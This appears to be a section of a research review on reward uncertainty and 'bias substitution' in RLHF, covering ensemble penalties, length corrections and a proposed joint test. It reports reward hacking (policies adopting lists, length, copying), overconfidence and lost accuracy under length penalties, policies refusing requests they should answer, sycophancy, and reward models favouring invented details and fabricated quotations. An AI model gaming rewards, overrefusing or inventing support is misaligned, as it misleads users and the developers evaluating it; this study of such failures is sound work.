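Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive Coste and colleagues' three rules from one formula:

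effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)).

The average is over the ensemble's scores, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so β sets the variance multiplier that Coste and colleagues had to tune.

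With β = 1, the full formula gives the hedged answer 0.99 and the false answer 0.75. The variance rule gave the false answer only 0.32, and the two methods differ because one outlying score makes the distribution far from normal. With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives the false answer −8.5, far below all five models' scores, while the full formula gives it 0.16. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although they estimate that a variance computed from five models is typically off by about 71%.

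The derivation also shows that pessimism is a choice. The formula assumes an adversary who shifts the rewards downward and incurs a penalty for doing so. If developers instead average over the uncertainty in the ordinary Bayesian way, both minus signs become plus signs and uncertainty raises the reward. The false answer would then get 2.53 at β = 1. The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula is no more reliable than the uncertainty estimates it uses.

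### Other ways to use it

UARM shrinks the advantages of uncertain answers in GRPO without changing their scores. It multiplies each advantage by S / (S + N), where N is the noise implied by that answer's interval and S is the variance in the group's scores that noise doesn't explain. Pan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A useful answer scores 8 and a long, buzzword-filled one scores 20, which pulls the group's average up to 9. Ordinary GRPO then gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one an advantage of +1.66.

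If the padded answer has a wide interval, UARM cuts its advantage to nearly zero, so the policy no longer learns to imitate it. But the formula still measures every answer against the unweighted average of 9, so the useful answer's advantage stays negative and the policy still learns to avoid it.

Banerjee and colleagues multiply the penalty for drifting from the starting model by the variance of the score, which increases the penalty for moving toward answers with uncertain scores. In a simulation with three possible answers, a policy that ignored uncertainty ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, while a policy that accounted for it did so 0.15% of the time. The simulation assumed that errors in the scores average to zero.

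Xu and colleagues send comparisons that their reward model is uncertain about to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, a test built to exaggerate differences in style, the reward model alone chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the judge the most uncertain 44% of comparisons raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number were picked at random. The benefit for a trained policy was much smaller. Its score on the Arena-Hard prompts was 28.1 without the judge, 28.5 when comparisons were sent at random, and 29.8 when they were chosen by uncertainty. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

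### What ensembles prevent

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using a large reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to give the final answers a "true" score. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest-score and variance rules kept the true score from falling as the ensemble's score rose, even with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. With PPO, the two rules also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited improvement.

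Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each version. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining gave different answers the top score, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked best. When choosing among summaries, the largest such ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. A still larger reward model judged these comparisons.

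Reward hacking persisted despite the ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful began writing about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a policy so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

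### Cautious scores, confident answers

The dislike of hedges is probably a shared error of this kind, since all members learn from the same judges. Suppose the five reward models from the example now score the false answer, a plain "1859" without the archive numbers, at 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Its mean is 1.4, against 1.0 for the hedged "1869". The two variances are equal, so the variance penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, 0.01 in the example, and the false answer keeps its lead of 0.4 whatever the value of λ. It also wins on the lowest score, by 1.2 to 0.8.

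*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the general result for averaged scores. As an ensemble grows, the policy's true performance approaches the level it would reach if the policy were trained on the average over all possible reward models of that type. The gap, which is the random part of the error, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so going from 5 members to 20 halves it. If the members share a bias, the policy converges on that bias.

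Mixing reward models from different developers might not help, because the five that Fein and colleagues audited came from three developers and all penalized hedging. Two of the five also belong to the series that *RewardUQ* found to be the best starting point, so an ensemble of heads built on one of those two would probably penalize hedging too. Removing the penalty requires a correction that targets hedging directly.

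The simulated experiments can't reveal this problem. If the large reward model that stands in for the truth penalizes hedges, a policy that drops them will look like an improvement.

An uncertainty penalty could discourage good hedges. Suppose an answer explains that two sources give different dates for the canal's opening. If few training answers look like that, the reward models may score it very differently from one another, and the penalty would lower its score while barely changing the score of the familiar answer, "1859".

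### Where disagreement is informative

The method works best on unusual answers that exploit one model's mistake, like the one with the archive numbers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how closely disagreement between two reward models tracked an answer's quality, as scored by a third, stronger one. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, which is almost no relationship, but −0.70 for answers from a policy trained to score high with one reward model and low with the other. They conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, and they instead use disagreement to find bad answers for retraining the reward model.

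Xu and colleagues' results suggest that uncertainty can also catch some errors caused by style. Their reward model scored 44.9%, worse than chance, on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style. Referring 44% of all the benchmark's comparisons to the judge raised the score on the hard part to 65.3% when they were chosen by uncertainty and 59.1% when chosen at random. Referring every comparison raised it to 78.9%, so the reward model was sure about many of the comparisons it got wrong. The largest gains on the benchmark were in mathematics and programming, so the uncertainty estimate may have been detecting unfamiliar subjects more than misleading style.

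Only one of these experiments, by Eisenstein and colleagues, trained policies for factuality. It rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with the article. Ensembles did little better than single reward models, and varying their members' pretraining made hardly any difference. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this. Leaving out numbers is cautious in a way, but the policies learned it from the consistency reward, not from a penalty for uncertainty.

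None of the experiments measured hedging. A direct test would train two policies with the same ensemble, one on the mean score and one on the penalized score, and compare how often each hedges its right and wrong answers.

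## Bias substitution: when correcting one fault creates another

Most corrections target one fault in the reward, such as too much credit for length or too little for doubt. The other faults remain, and the policy still learns to raise the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but more of them were wrong, and it stated slightly higher confidence. They use the term bias substitution for cases where correcting one fault shifts training pressure onto a correlated one.

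### Success, overcorrection and substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model with the same drift penalty, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed. A feature such as length is spurious if it gives no information about quality once the question and the answer's other features are known.

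| True quality | No other spurious feature moved | Another spurious feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Training that corrects one fault but creates another can easily be mistaken for a success. For example, a policy might become more accurate but also more inclined to flatter its users, and a test of accuracy would show only the improvement.

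Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one helps. Alternatively, the feature being corrected for may be informative, as length is when longer answers contain more supported claims. In that case, no correction strength helps. Training at several strengths can show which cause applies.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human votes may succeed where one fitted to a language model's votes fails.

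### A worked example

Hedging and showing reasoning both take extra words, so a reward for length can accidentally offset a penalty for hedging. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 for the right year, 0.05 for each word and 0.6 for an answer without a hedge. The policy is unsure when the Suez Canal opened and can reach 1869 only by working it out. It produces three answers.

| Answer | Words | Original score | Score without the length term |
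|---|---|---|---|
| "Digging began in 1859 and took about ten years, so I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869, though I'm not certain of the exact year." | 26 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859." | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Removing the length term gives the short, confident, wrong answer the highest reward of the three, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If the starting model gives the first two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective favours the right answer by about 8,000 to 1 under the original reward and the wrong one by 2.7 to 1 under the corrected reward.

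A flat "1869" would score 1.1 after the correction and beat all three, but training can reinforce only answers the policy produces. A test set written by someone who knows the date might well pair a flat "1869" with a flat "1859". The reward model ranks that pair correctly before and after the correction, so the test would show that the length bias was gone and accuracy was intact.

### Measuring a correction and training on it

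Developers usually measure a correction on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. In the simplest correction for length bias, developers fit the reward as a weighted sum of features across those answers, then subtract the length term. If they repeat the fit on the same answers, the weight on length is zero and the other weights are unchanged. This result follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence of what the policy will do after training.

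A simplified model shows what training adds. Assume that each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers, and that the reward gives length a weight of a. Removing that weight changes the average of another feature by

−ρa / β,

where ρ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting model's answers. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.3, and both a and β are 0.1, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The reward's weight on confidence doesn't appear in the formula. Confidence rises even if that weight is zero, because the old reward for length had been holding it down.

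Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from failure. They change only the starting model and keep the audit answers, reward model, correction and measure of true quality the same. The table shows their four cases with a and β set to 1. Quality depends on a third feature, and confidence stands for any other spurious feature.

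| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every statistic computed from the audit answers, including ranking accuracy, win rate and correlation with length, is identical in the four cases. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every audit answer. Adding more categories of test answers doesn't help as long as the set stays fixed.

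The proof requires audit answers that differ from the starting model's own. If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, an evaluator can weight each one by e^(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

The theorem also shows only that audit scores can mislead, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) in which accuracy on a standard benchmark was a useful but far from complete guide to the performance of the resulting policies. Across ten reward models of varying quality, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 when the reward models picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after PPO.

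A second theorem states that an evaluator can always identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in answers from both trained policies. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, because the outcomes are combinations of those measurements. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to list every feature that might change.

### The length-penalty experiment

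For the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the hedging audit, scored the answers. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. A second test used 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and in a third, a user pushed back on the policy's answers. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

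| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
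| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers abandoned under pushback | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy was wrong more often, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The penalty caused this damage, since training without it left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence unchanged. The penalized policy did not become clearly more willing to give in to users.

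Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between the policy's average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for the other 4, though the policy should have become much less confident as its accuracy fell.

The cause is less certain than the measurements. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedges add tokens and already score lower with reward models, so a length penalty leads the policy to drop them. But they didn't count hedges or test whether the trained policy's more confident answers received higher rewards. The confidence in the table is a number the policy outputs when prompted, which may not match the wording of its ordinary answers. They also didn't record refusals, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. MMLU can't rule out general damage to the policy's written answers because its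 answers are single letters.

The label "substitution" also assumes that confidence is spurious, meaning that it doesn't predict accuracy among answers to the same question. Nobody tested this, though confidence did predict accuracy across TriviaQA questions (AUROC 0.72). If it also does so among answers to the same question, this result would count as overcorrection under the same definitions. Either way, the penalty made the policy worse in a way that didn't show up in length or MMLU scores.

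### A small policy and a strong penalty

One objection is that the penalty was unusually strong. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the shorter answer a 98% chance of winning if the two would otherwise score equally. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm was clear only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

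The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 suggests that the four runs varied a lot. Larger models might keep more of their accuracy when they write less, but the experiment didn't test any.

Some evidence from other models points to a different side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested a similar length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Answers still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution. Policies refused requests they should have answered. The evidence for this is a set of examples, with no measured comparison to unpenalized policies. Still, it suggests that a length penalty can make a policy overcautious as well as overconfident.

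### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on the five reward models from the hedging audit. One, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, this correction cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

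The improvement doesn't appear when comparing answers to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons a reward model makes when it picks the best of 64 answers. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. A curve fitted across prompts can't separate the reward model's response to length from differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers than others.

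The correction had a mixed effect on the chosen answers. On school mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a right answer 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after. On AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models, raised it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth, with no change larger than two points.

The other correction was null-space projection, the method used to remove the hedging direction. It moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, yet with AllenAI-Llama-8B the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this method, and the team ran the rival method at its default strength, so the results are weak evidence about which is better. They do show that a correction can move the correlation toward zero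 and still lead to worse choices, but not whether substitution was the reason, because nobody measured confidence or agreement in the chosen answers.

The same paper's review of 30 published corrections found this omission in all of them. Five had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from the re-tests. Twelve others reported better policies after training but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The corrections didn't necessarily fail, and some, including ODIN, have direct evidence of benefit.

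### Length and agreement

A length penalty might also make a policy more agreeable, since disagreeing usually takes some explanation. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this link in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

Responses that endorsed the post author's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140). A reward for brevity could therefore favour endorsement. But this is a correlation, and the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured agreement by the models' separate one-word verdicts instead. In the training experiment, a length penalty produced no clear increase in capitulation.

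Verbosity and sycophancy may also increase together in some settings. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026) found that policies trained to exploit a reward model through verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. Developers therefore can't assume that a length penalty will increase or reduce sycophancy.

### Correcting several features together

In the worked example, correcting both features would solve the problem of one correction shifting pressure onto the other. With both the length and confidence terms removed, the hedged "1869" scores 0.5 and both wrong answers score 0. But the two wrong answers now tie, so the reward can no longer favour the one with a warning.

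Real reward models have many more features to correct. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, examined the reward model they used in their training experiment. The researchers rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger judge's preferences. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that the judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Correcting for length and confidence would leave these biases in place, and they directly threaten factual support.

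Fein and colleagues found that null-space projection also reduced a bias toward certain answer positions, but it didn't work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. They suggest that these features are too entangled with signs of quality and with one another, so a joint projection may not be able to remove sycophancy.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) describes a method meant to remove several biases at once, including ones that a simple linear correction would miss. Lamparth and colleagues classify its outcome as undetermined because its tests don't distinguish reduced bias from a general improvement in performance. Correcting biases together leaves fewer ways for one to replace another, but developers still have to train a policy to learn whether the correction worked.

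### A joint test for cautious, supported answers

The same reasoning gives a practical test for any reward meant to favour cautious, supported answers:

1. Train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and β, one on the original reward and one on the new reward. Picking the best of many answers is a cheaper first check, but it explores less than training does.
2. Collect answers from both policies to questions that were not in the training set.
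3. Measure length, confidence, agreement with the user and accuracy on the same policies. Grade accuracy against known answers, or with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
4. Repeat with several seeds, a weaker version of the correction and a starting model from another family.

Average confidence isn't enough for this purpose, and the other measures also need some detail.

| Measure | Desired result | Warning sign |
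|---|---|---|
| Length, alongside the number of supported claims | Fewer words with as many supported claims | Supported claims fall along with the words |
| Confidence and hedging, on right and wrong answers separately | More doubt on wrong answers than on right ones | Doubt rises or falls equally on both |
| Agreement with users, when they are right and when they are wrong | The policy accepts valid corrections and resists false ones | It gives in to false corrections more often |
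| Accuracy on open-ended questions, with refusals counted separately | Fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones | Right answers fall, or refusals replace them |

Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. A policy trained on a narrower spread may look more restrained only because it learned less.

Four seeds were enough to detect a 15-point fall in accuracy in the length-penalty experiment, but too few to tell whether the 4-point fall at λ = 4 was real. A small study that finds no side effects may have missed them. The test also measures only four features, and a policy could do well on all of them and still have learned to invent quotations. A reward for supported answers therefore also needs a check that the cited sources exist and support the claims.
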